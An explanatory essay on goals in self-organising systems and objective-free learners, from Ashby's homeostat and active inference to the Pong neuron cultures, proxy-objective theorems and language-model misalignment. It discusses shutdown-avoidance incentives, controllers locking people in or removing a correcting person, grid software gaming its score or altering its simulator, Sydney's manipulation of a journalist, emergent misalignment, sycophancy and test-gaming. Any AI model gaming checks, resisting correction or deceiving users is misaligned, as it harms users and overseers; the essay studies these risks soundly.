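*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes the homeostat, a machine Ashby built on this principle. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents push on the receiving units' magnets. Every connection has a sign and a strength. With some settings, a displaced magnet returns to the centre, but with others the pushes reinforce one another and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

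Each unit also has a rotary switch with 25 positions, which can set the sign and strength of its incoming connections. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet is back in range.

Suppose a single unit feeds back into itself, and each step multiplies its magnet's deviation by 1 + a, where a is the current switch setting. With a = 0.5, a 2° deviation grows to 3°, then 4.5°, and reaches 51° on the eighth step, past the 45° limit, so the switch moves. If the next setting is a = 0.2, the deviation grows to 62° and the switch moves again. If the one after that is a = −0.5, the deviation falls to 31°, then 15°, and the setting stays. The machine keeps the first setting that holds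 the magnet in range without comparing it to others, so every setting that does this counts as equally good.

Ashby compared this with an autopilot. If someone connects an autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but then its switches would step until a setting levelled the plane. When Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit, the first new setting restored stability. After a second reversal, the unit needed four new settings to become stable again.

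He argued that this saves a great deal of design work. Making an ordinary system of 1,000 variables stable means adjusting at least 1,000 parameters correctly, while he thought a self-rewiring one would need about six specifications. The drawback is that the search takes time. If each variable has an even chance of getting a suitable setting, and all of them must be right at once, four variables need 16 tries on average and twenty need about a million. Even 16 tries might take too long for a plane controlled by a badly connected homeostat.

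The machine also adapts to whatever is present while it searches. Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together, and the homeostat found new stable settings. When he removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again, because the new settings were stable only with the fibre in place.

### What sets the range

Ashby set the homeostat's range by building its relays to close at about 45°. He argued that an animal's behaviour must start to change at a threshold between the normal value of a vital quantity and the limit of survival. Evolution can put the threshold there, since animals with a badly placed one die. An artificial network doesn't go through this selection unless someone sets it up.

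A trainer can also use a viable range to teach an unrelated task. Ashby wanted magnet 2 to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed magnet 1. If it moved in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 to an extreme position, which set the switches stepping. After two such punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted and kept giving it. Ashby, rather than the 45° limit, specified the task by deciding when to disturb the machine. He noted that the trainer is then part of the system's feedback.

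The same idea works in a neural network. Di Paolo (2006) describes a light-seeking robot that adapted after an experimenter swapped left and right in its vision. Each neuron's activity had to stay within a range, and local plasticity depended on that activity. The range isn't defined in terms of light, so the method works only if steering the wrong way pushes neurons out of range.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

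The modern version replaces fixed limits with probabilities. If an agent has an internal model that gives each observation o a probability p(o), the surprise of o is −log₂ p(o) bits. An observation with a probability of ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Surprise in this sense doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

Surprise is often hard to calculate, because an observation can have many hidden causes and the agent would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Variational free energy is an upper bound on it. Write x for the hidden cause, p(x,o) for the probability that the model gives to the cause and the observation together, and q(x) for the agent's current belief about the cause. Then

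F = Σ q(x) log₂ [ q(x) / p(x,o) ]

= −log₂ p(o) + D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(x) and the correct belief p(x|o), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. It equals the surprise when the belief is correct.

Suppose a heater has a 20% chance of being broken. The room is cold 10% of the time when the heater works and 90% of the time when it doesn't. The joint probability of a cold room and a working heater is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and that of a cold room and a broken heater is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A cold room therefore has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.94 bits. If the room is cold, the correct probability that the heater is broken is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

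| Belief that the heater is broken | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.64 bits |
| 20%, the belief before looking | 2.69 |
| 50% | 2.06 |
| 69%, the correct belief | 1.94 |
| 100% | 2.47 |

An agent that adjusts its belief to lower F therefore reaches the right answer without first calculating p(o). De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, also writes the surprise as complexity minus accuracy, so a good belief fits the data without discarding what the agent already knew. Complexity is how far the belief moved from its starting point, here 0.82 bits. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that each possible cause gives to the observation, here −1.13 bits.

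The agent cannot lower F below 1.94 bits by changing its beliefs alone. To lower it further, the agent has to change what it observes. If it warms the room, the surprise falls to −log₂ 0.74, or 0.43 bits. Combining belief revision with action in this way is called active inference, which comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. In de Vries's formulation of the principle, systems that hold themselves together over time can, under suitable assumptions, be described as if they minimise free energy. Free energy is then an implicit objective, like SAILnet's reconstruction error.

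### Where the preferences enter

In the heater example, the model's 74% for a warm room is a forecast, but it also becomes a target once the agent acts to make it come true. This is a problem if the agent keeps learning, because after a hundred cold days it would raise its probability for cold, find cold less surprising and do less to warm the room. Some expectations can therefore work as goals only if they are protected from contrary evidence.

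Active inference makes the separation explicit when it looks ahead. An agent can't yet know what it will observe, so it scores each plan by its expected free energy. In the usual form, as Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, set it out,

G = − average of log₂ p̃(o) − expected information gain about x

The averages are over the observations the plan is likely to produce. The preferred distribution, p̃(o), gives high probability to observations the agent is supposed to bring about. The first term is low when the plan leads to those observations. The second term lowers G for plans that would help the agent learn about hidden causes, so it works like the information-gain reward for curiosity.

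The first term needs p̃(o), a desired distribution that someone or something has to supply. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) states that this distribution "plays the role of the reward function". *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) likewise notes that free energy minimisation covers both intrinsic and extrinsic goals, unlike empowerment. Supporters often present active inference as a way to do without rewards, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as at its core independent of extrinsic rewards. That is fair for the second term, which needs no preferences.

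The translation between the two is easy to write down. Take any loss L that a designer wants to keep low, and set

p̃ = e^(−βL) / Z

where β sets how strong the preference is and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The natural logarithm of p̃ is −βL minus a constant, so a plan that makes preferred observations likely is simply a plan with a low average loss. If L is the squared distance from 20°C, p̃ is a bell curve around 20°C and the agent behaves like a thermostat. If L is minus the profit, with profit limited to some finite range, p̃ is highest at the largest profit and the agent is a maximiser. The formula permits both, so an agent that minimises free energy doesn't necessarily have a set point.

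Biehl and colleagues separated active inference into its components and found that other intrinsic motivations, including empowerment, can replace expected free energy while the agent still infers and chooses actions in much the same way. The objective can therefore be chosen separately from the methods for inference and action selection, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Active inference therefore still has to prove its practical advantages. Akgül and colleagues write that it had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems. Their method, which combines active inference with reinforcement learning, brought substantial gains on a range of control tasks, but it still learns from a reward function. De Vries argues that active inference suits robots with little time or power because they can stop the calculation early and still use the result, but he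 offers no benchmark comparisons.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that aims to avoid surprise could go into a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen and it could predict that perfectly. Animals don't do this, which critics have taken as evidence against the whole theory.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, replied that surprise depends on the model. A person's model gives a low probability to sitting in the dark for days without food, so that situation is highly surprising, however steady the sensations are. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts the point formally. H(S), the entropy of an agent's states, is lowest in the dark room, but the agent minimises its long-run surprise under a particular model m, which can include an innate or learned aversion to low blood sugar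 or thirst.

A small example tests the reply. An agent has two possible observations, food and nothing. It can stay in the room, where it always observes nothing, or go out to a tree that has fruit with probability ½. If it goes out, it learns whether the tree has fruit, which is 1 bit of information.

| Preferred probability of food | G for staying | G for going out |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.32 | 1.20 |
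| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.20 |

The agent chooses the option with the lower score. As the reply predicts, an agent that prefers food leaves the dark room, and one with no preferences stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accepts this and remarks that a bat might expect to spend a long time in a dark room, although people don't.

In the middle row, by contrast, the agent has no preference between food and nothing, so it goes outside only for information. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on this effect to argue that minimising expected free energy leads to curious actions and so takes agents out of dark rooms. But once the agent knows about the tree, both choices have a G of 1, and it has no reason to go out again. Curiosity therefore doesn't explain why an agent would return to the tree for food.

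Sun and Firestone (2020) renewed the objection, arguing that when people dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity or read poetry, not all of it is exploration that is useful later. *Controlled Optimism*, a reply by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, treats goals as predictions with high precision, meaning that contrary evidence hardly changes them. Some of these predictions are innate, such as those about the state of the body, while others come from habit, parents or friends.

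Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this answer to the dark-room objection a bias towards optimism, since such an agent predicts that it will have a full stomach and acts to make the prediction true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) says the objection is easy to dismiss but the word "optimism" is misleading. An agent whose model favoured dark rooms would stay in one for the same reason that another agent leaves.

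The defenders are right that minimising surprise doesn't entail sitting in a dark room. On their account, an animal leaves the room because its model gives being there a low probability. But that low probability also needs explaining. Biologists can look for the explanation in evolution and learning. For an artificial agent, the explanation is usually that a designer chose p̃(o).

### Living neurons and a game of Pong

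Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tried to use surprise as a teaching signal without giving the learner a preferred distribution. They connected living neurons to a simplified version of Pong, an early video game in which a paddle moves up and down to return a ball. They grew the neurons in a layer on a chip covered in electrodes, using either about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million derived from human stem cells.

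Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. Its position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Software counted the electrical spikes in two groups of regions elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one group moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they gave pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball set off in a random direction. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to reduce surprise, the cultures should settle into activity that avoids the random pulses by hitting the ball.

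The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. The three controls were chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulation driven by random noise. Only the mouse and human cultures made significantly longer rallies in the later period, when both also did better than all the controls. Dividing the reported t values (6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells) by the square root of the number of sessions for each cell type gives a rough effect size. The average improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, based on how much improvement varied between sessions.

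The human cultures started significantly worse than the empty chips and the simulation, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The significance tests also appear to treat each session as independent evidence, although the 239 sessions with neurons came from only 20 cultures. The standard of play was low, and any rally of more than three hits counted as long. In the later period, the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the simulation, but not significantly more than the empty chips.

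A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Predictable pulses | Random pulses, then a restart | Yes |
| Silent | No special signal | Silence, then a restart | No |
| No feedback | No special signal | The ball bounces on | No |

In the later period the silent condition still did better than no feedback, though by a smaller margin than the full stimulus did. Receiving the ball's position was therefore not enough, and the culture's actions also had to affect what happened to it.

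It is less clear that unpredictability was what mattered. The signals after hits and misses also differed in voltage, frequency and duration, and the researchers chose the higher voltage because they expected it to be more disruptive. They also suggest that the rapid pulses after a hit may strengthen the connections then in use, while the random pulses after a miss disturb them. This explanation resembles Ashby forcing magnet 3 to its limit until the machine did what he wanted, and it doesn't require the neurons to predict anything. A fairer test would give all cultures the same pulses after a miss, in a fixed pattern for some and a random pattern for others.

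The cultures' activity only partly fits the surprise account. Its entropy rose after random pulses, as the researchers predicted, but it rose even more after silence, although the cultures learned less from silence. The researchers concede that minimising entropy may be too simple an explanation and call the results supportive but not conclusive.

The researchers also didn't assign the experiments at random, and the cultures didn't reliably keep what they had learned from one day to the next. The set-up had been tuned in a pilot study, where an algorithm switched between several layouts of the paddle regions and favoured those with which the cultures returned the ball more often. The researchers adopted the layout it chose most, although they later found that the pilot's filter for removing the stimulation from the recordings had been unreliable.

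Much of the public argument was about wording. The paper claims that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter by 30 scientists, objected to that claim. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues answered that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" and which doesn't require any experience. They also acknowledged that they had left out earlier research that their critics listed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, said she thought the work was robust and the result unsurprising, and described what the cultures did as simple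 circuit responses. Byrne's *Human Brain Cells in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* discloses that Kagan is an employee and shareholder of Cortical Labs, the company that developed the system.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later paper, compares how much experience mouse and human cultures on the same system need to learn with how much deep reinforcement learning needs. The comparison is useful to engineers, but the speed of learning can't show whether the neurons were avoiding surprise or only being disturbed until they stopped missing.

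People set the goal of hitting the ball. The program detected hits and misses and changed the stimulation accordingly, so the neurons received no score, only the stimulation that people had chosen for each outcome. Success in an environment can guide a self-organising network without a loss function or a backward error signal, but someone still has to define success and link it to the network's input.

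### Are set points safer than maximisation?

The hope is that an agent with set points will stop once it has enough of everything. A factory controller told to keep 100 spare parts in stock has no reason to add a millionth, unlike one told to maximise its stock. Set points also limit trade-offs between quantities. The homeostat isn't stable until all four magnets are in range, whereas an agent that maximises a total can let one quantity collapse if another rises enough.

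A set point can also weaken the incentive to avoid shutdown. In the earlier example of shuffled rewards, with shutdown and three other states, shutdown was best for a maximiser in only a quarter of the cases. If each state is instead either acceptable or not, shutdown is acceptable in half of the possible assignments when two of the four states are acceptable, and in three-quarters when three are. The more states are acceptable, the fewer cases there are in which the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. Designers could also declare shutdown acceptable from the start.

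An agent that only has to stay in an acceptable state can still end up maximising, because in practice it can't be sure of staying there. Suppose a controller's only goal is to keep a building between 19°C and 21°C for as many hours of the year as possible. Ordinary heating succeeds 99% of the time, which leaves 88 hours out of range. A second boiler cuts this to 9 hours. Locking the doors so that nobody can let in cold air cuts it to 1, so the controller will lock them. The target temperature is bounded, but the controller can always make it a little more certain that the building stays in range.

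An agent that accepts any plan reaching 99% has no incentive to go further, but it could still choose the plan with the locked doors, which also reaches 99%. The designer needs to give the agent another reason to prefer ordinary heating, such as a penalty for interfering with people, or make it a quantilizer, which chooses among actions that people would normally take.

The strength of the preference matters too. With a bell-curve preference of width σ, a deviation of d degrees carries a penalty of d²/(2σ²), in natural units. Being a degree too cold therefore carries a penalty of 0.5 if σ is 1°C, and 50 if σ is 0.1°C. If the designer has also set a penalty of 5 for locking someone out, the controller with the wider curve would let the room cool by a degree, while the one with the narrower curve would lock the door. A designer who narrows the curve to make the thermostat more accurate may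 not realise that this also changes how it treats people. If the designer forgot to include a penalty for locking people out, neither width would prevent it.

A simple regulator that doesn't plan can also take drastic steps. Ashby quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached to an object by its foot. When Jennings sent a stream of carmine grains at it, it first bent to one side, then reversed the current of water around its mouth, then contracted into its tube, where it couldn't feed. If the grains kept coming, it contracted so violently that it broke its attachment and swam away. Each response disrupted the animal's life more than the one before, and it tried the most drastic only after the others had failed. Ashby's homeostat instead moves to whichever setting comes next on its switch, so a drastic response is as likely to come first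 as last. A machine of this kind that could remove the source of a disturbance might do so, even if the source were a person trying to correct it.

Walters and colleagues tested a more cautious use of the idea, in which free energy measures risk instead of driving the agent. Their gatekeeper is a separate program that watches another agent, simulates what may happen next, and steps in when the expected free energy is too high. The gatekeeper's preferences are hidden from the agent, which is meant to make them harder to exploit. For work where surprises are dangerous, Walters and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the information term, so that the score penalises plans expected to change the agent's beliefs. In the dark-room example, this would raise the no-preference agent's score for going out from 0 to 2, so the agent would stay in, which may be what the designer of such a system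 wants.

The gatekeeper was tested in a simulation of 24 cars on a motorway. Twelve cars were background traffic and twelve began with an aggressive driving policy. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and averaged its estimate of risk with those of nearby gatekeepers. It switched its car to a defensive policy when the risk rose above 2.2 and back when it fell below 1.8. With gatekeepers in four of the twelve cars, crashes were slightly less common than with none. With gatekeepers in all twelve, crashes were much less common, and for a time the cars did better on a combined measure of speed and safety than with either policy alone. Driving defensively throughout still led to the fewest crashes.

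The experiment supports gatekeepers more strongly than it supports free energy. The simulated cars could observe everything and the researchers assumed that their loss function was right, so they dropped the information term, which left ordinary expected utility with later losses discounted. They set the threshold of 2 and the penalties for speed, crashes and closeness by judgement. The gatekeeper was restrained because it could choose only between two driving policies that people had already written. However high the risk rose, the most extreme thing it could do was drive carefully.

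## Whether leaving out the task objective prevents wrong goals

Walters and colleagues chose the penalties for speed, crashes and closeness that their motorway gatekeepers used. Such a list covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, which is the main reason to hope that a network with no written task would be safer. That hope is justified only if no other part of the design supplies a goal.

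### What a written objective leaves out

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they have a system optimise a measurable proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of software that manages an electricity grid and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the software can improve its score by loosening the thresholds.

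Suppose it can loosen them by up to ten steps. After x steps there are 10 − x shutdowns a year, and the expected harm from the added risk of a serious blackout equals that of x²/4 shutdowns.

| Steps loosened | Shutdowns (the proxy) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 |

The thresholds were a little too strict, so a system that loosens them by two steps does some good. A more powerful optimiser loosens them by ten steps, which earns a perfect score but leaves the grid two and a half times worse off than doing nothing would have. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

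The designers could require the software to pass simulated safety tests as well, but it might then alter the simulator. They can fix each loophole once they find it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that there are too many to list in advance.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Most published cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless. Marklund and colleagues ask when such exploitation would be catastrophic. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy objective before the agent knows how its environment works. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected score. They call the objective consequentialist because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it.

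They compare two extreme cases. In one, a humanoid robot runs on an untrained network, so its movements reflect no information about the world or about what anyone wants. It falls over and stays there, useless but harmless. In the other, a superintelligent robot maximises the score that an untrained network gives its camera images. The highest-scoring images may look nothing like the present world, and the robot can rearrange things until it sees them. They define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold between these two cases.

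A toy example shows why a safe proxy needs so much information. Suppose one possible outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in 100 is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which ones are attainable. An agent that acts at random reaches a safe outcome 90% of the time, because it mostly leaves things as they are, while an agent that maximises an uninformative proxy reaches one 0.1% of the time. Picking out one safe outcome takes about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. But that outcome has only a 1% chance of being attainable, so the proxy has to give high scores to roughly 100 safe outcomes, of which on average only one will be attainable.

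The general theorem sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the designer's true preferences r* and the proxy r̂:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could attain the easiest outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins. The first lands heads at the success rate the threshold requires, and the second at the success rate of an agent with an uninformative proxy, plus an allowance for variation. In the toy case, which needs no allowance, matching the random agent's 90% gives D = 8.5 bits and p = 0.01, so the proxy must carry at least 850 bits about what people want.

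The bound relies on the strong assumptions that nobody can correct the proxy once the agent starts to learn, that the agent optimises perfectly, and that whether an outcome is desirable is unrelated to whether it is attainable. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This last assumption is the least realistic, because people's preferences have patterns, and anyone who learns that a blackout is bad in one city can guess that it is bad in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value. The bound stays large if a whole group is as hard to attain as a single outcome.

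The proxy's size also depends on figures that nobody knows. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to attain any given outcome, and the designer accepts a 50% success rate. The proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, which would take at least 4 billion yes-or-no judgements to collect. That is only half a gigabyte, and large collections of text are thousands of times bigger, although only part of that text concerns what people want. For their grid software, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

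They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's abilities are limited. When a constraint keeps the agent's behaviour close enough to the harmless default, some proxy will improve on that default, much as two steps of loosening improved the grid.

Leaving out the written objective helps a network serve people's ends only if no other goal takes its place. The model treats simple or random behaviour as safe, which seems to favour networks without a written objective. But the theorem depends on how much information an objective carries about people's wishes, whether a person wrote the objective or a system learned it from data. A goal that arose without any reference to those wishes is like the score that the untrained network gives to images, and a capable agent pursuing it would be close to the second robot.

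### A network with no single score

A defender of self-organised networks can answer that these networks don't maximise any single quantity. The theorem applies to an agent that ranks all outcomes by one fixed score. Kohonen's rule doesn't follow the gradient of any energy function, so a system built from similar rules might not rank outcomes this way.

In the Harvard dissertation *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, Li (2024) suggests that a learner can behave usefully without optimising any outcome in its environment, and that constant internal noise keeps it from settling on an optimum. Li contrasts animals, which rarely stay with one task for more than a few minutes or hours, with an agent trained on a video game, which pursues the game's score for its whole existence.

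The first part of the argument is correct that the theorem proves nothing about a system without a fixed ranking, but that doesn't make the system harmless. Local rules can reliably drive behaviour towards one outcome even though no part of the network represents it, just as Kohonen's chain of neurons sorts itself into order every time. Marklund and colleagues leave open a similar question about ordinary trained networks, which no longer explicitly optimise anything once their weights stop changing. Some researchers worry that these networks may still act as if they were optimising something.

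### A preference for strong signals

Li's own experiments are a good test, because they use a network with no reward function. The network is called PaN, for prediction and noise. The smallest version has two neurons joined by one connection, and its energy is

E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½(x₁ − Wx₀)²

where s is the signal that the network senses, x₀ and x₁ are the neurons' activities, and W is the weight of the connection. The first term is small when the first neuron matches the signal, and the second is small when the first neuron correctly predicts the second. At every step, the activities and the weight move slightly in the direction that lowers E, and the program adds random noise to each. The network then acts. If x₁ is above zero, the next signal is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0.

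The energy E does not explicitly favour the stronger signal. It is 0 whether the network perfectly predicts a signal of 0 or a signal of 0.5. Yet with the right amount of noise, the network chose the signal-producing action 96% of the time.

The network easily leaves the silent state but rarely leaves the state with a signal, because the latter is more stable. With W at 1 and a signal of 0.5, x₁ settles at 0.5, and a small random push can't carry it below zero. Without a signal, x₁ settles at 0, on the border between the two actions, so the next push may switch the action. Ashby's homeostat similarly kept changing its switches until it reached a stable setting.

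Li tried 100 combinations of noise levels, with 100 runs of each. Four of them show how much the result depends on this choice.

| Noise in activities | Noise in the weight | Time spent on the action with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51% |
| 0.0075 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 6% |

In the top row, each run settled on one action at random, so the average combines runs that behave in opposite ways. In the bottom row, the network avoids the signal. Noise in the weight reaches the second neuron only when there is a signal to multiply, so the network is steadier without one.

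The same energy function can therefore produce a network that seeks the signal or one that avoids it, depending on the noise level, which doesn't look like a goal. A designer who tries several noise levels and keeps the one at which the network collects the most signal has selected for signal-seeking without stating it as an objective.

A larger network, with 30 neurons between input and output, had six actions with evenly spaced signals and learned to choose the strongest. Li's explanation is that a strong input lets the network stay with one action using smaller weights, which pass on less noise. When Li reversed the order of the signals during a run, so that the best action became the worst, the network moved to the new best action over the next 500,000 steps.

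*Neuron-level Prediction and Noise can Implement Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior* (Li, Brenner and colleagues, 2024) describes the network's behavior as reward-seeking, but the reward is the strength of the input, and the experimenters decide which actions produce it. Li's dissertation acknowledges that the model has no demonstrated way to represent harmful stimuli, so a strong signal from a burn would presumably attract the network as much as one from food.

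Li also gave networks two separate signals, each tied to its own action, and a third action with no signal. The networks avoided the third action. Across 500 runs they chose the other two equally often overall, but some runs stayed with one action for a long time and others switched often. The starting weights, the sequence of random noise and the wiring all biased the choice. The fewer connections an input had, the less often the network chose the matching action. Networks also strongly preferred an action if taking it made the activities adjust more slowly than the weights.

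These are tiny networks in simple settings, and a preference for one of two actions is very different from a dangerous goal. But they show that a system can acquire a goal without a reward function. They also give less reason to trust such systems to be predictable, since two copies with the same rules and surroundings can end up favouring different actions. People can check the two-neuron version thoroughly because Li and Jonah Brenner derived its stable states with algebra, but Li leaves predicting the long-term behaviour of larger networks to future work.

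A designed reward can produce a similar preference. *From Spontaneous Ignitions to Sensorimotor Cell Assemblies via Dopamine* describes a spiking model of how infants learn hand actions. In this model, a global reward signal strengthened the circuits for rewarded actions until random noise triggered those circuits more often. An observer who saw only the two models' behaviour would struggle to tell which had a reward signal.

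### A teaching signal shaped by selection

*Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) removes the outside reward in another way, by giving each agent its own teacher. Twenty simulated agents move around a square world that contains food and poison. They have no map, but each agent can detect whether something lies to its left, ahead or to its right, and it receives a four-digit code for the object's colour.

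One network chooses among five movements. A second network of the same shape, the teacher, receives the same inputs and produces its own five outputs. After each step, backpropagation moves the first network's outputs slightly towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change during the agent's life.

The agents receive no reward while they are alive, but after 5,000 steps the program chooses parents by how much food they ate, mixes their starting weights and adds small mutations. It repeats this for 100 generations.

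Le compared these agents with two other groups on four maps, with 30 runs of each. One group evolved but couldn't learn during life. Each piece of food added one unit of energy and each piece of poison subtracted one. On the easiest map, this group averaged about 40 units less than the agents that both evolved and learned. On the two hardest maps, its agents ate nothing. Le attributes this to their being born with no tendency to move towards food or poison and being unable to change their behaviour during life. The other group had teachers but started every generation with new random weights, so the teaching signal was arbitrary rather than shaped by selection. Its average energy stayed close to zero, which Le takes to mean that the population never learned to distinguish food from poison.

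People had therefore still specified the task, through the rule for choosing parents. The task objective had moved up one level, as it had with the neuron goals that Schneider and colleagues found by computer search. It can have gaps at that level too. Le defines fitness in one place as the amount of food eaten and in another as energy, which poison also affects. Under the first definition, an agent would lose nothing by eating poison.

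*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two such levels. A slow outer process, such as survival or bankruptcy, measures real success and shapes a faster inner process that may be misguided. In Le's world, the outer process produces one score for a life of 5,000 steps, while the teacher produces a signal at every step. The teacher speeds up learning, but selection has tested it only in the surroundings where the agents evolved. If the designer stops selecting and moves the agents somewhere new, nothing corrects the teacher.

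*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways for a goal to go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows behaviour that nobody intended, as with the grid software. In goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even if the stated goal is perfect, a system learns a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing.

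Le's results don't rule out the possibility that the agents learned a wrong goal. The food was in the same region on all four maps, so agents that had learned to look for food would score about the same as agents that had learned a way of moving that took them to that region. Le's companion paper, *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), shows early generations wandering at random and later ones all reaching the food, which fits either explanation. Moving the food after training would help show which of the two the agents had learned.

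### Learning from text

Large language models are the most important case of a learner with no stated task. They aren't strictly self-organising, because backpropagation sets their weights. But in pretraining, the first stage, they are trained only to predict the next piece of text. Each prediction is scored on how well it matches the text, regardless of its effects in the world, so the objective isn't consequentialist.

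The training text still contains behaviour for the network to copy. Suppose that 2% of the text's replies to insults are threats. Training lowers the network's average prediction loss on these replies. For the choice between threats and other replies, this loss is lowest, at 0.141 bits, when the network gives threats a probability of exactly 2%. At 1%, the loss rises to 0.147 bits. A trained network that writes by sampling from its predictions will therefore answer insults with threats about as often as the text does.

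Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) that imitating text can reproduce any of humanity's vices. His first example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became jealous and spiteful in conversation and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes says the chatbot was trained entirely by imitation.

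His second example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow further training leads to broad misbehaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws and not disclosing them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was similar in both cases, so the broad change seems to have come from what the examples implied about the character of whoever wrote it.

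The models learned a goal, or at least a character, that nobody wrote. Their behaviour was also hard to predict, because someone who read the training examples would expect bad code but have little reason to expect hostility on other subjects. Byrnes's argument covers only behaviour, not whether the models have deeper motives.

One reader objected that vices in the training text can't explain why the Bing chatbot was so much worse than other models of its time, which had learned from similar data. Byrnes's account explains where such behaviour can come from, but not how much of it a given model will show. In the same discussion, he argues that a random network is only useless, so any recognisable pattern of misbehaviour has to come from somewhere in training. This argument applies well beyond language models.

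The later stages of training do have explicit targets, and Byrnes links each to a different kind of misbehaviour. Training on people's approval tends to produce flattery. Training on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, tends to produce ruthless attempts to pass them, and training on another model's approval encourages tricks that fool the judge. A reader suggested that imitation was by far the least frightening of the four methods, and Byrnes agreed that this seemed reasonable. He added that models trained by imitation alone are less capable, which is why companies also adopted the other methods.

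The best support that language models offer for leaving out a task objective is that a system that imitates people, though it has their faults, has no direct incentive to find loopholes in a score. Designers can also, at least in principle, filter those faults out of the text. But they are then deciding what the model should be like, and they can leave something out of the filter just as they can with an objective.

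### Nothing to compare behaviour with

A written objective, even a poor one, gives people something to check behaviour against. When the grid software loosens its thresholds, an engineer can read the scoring rule and work out why. It is harder to say whether a PaN network has malfunctioned when it stays with one signal and ignores the other. Li proposes that systems of this kind should select their own goals, so a preference that surprises the designer may be what the design was meant to allow.

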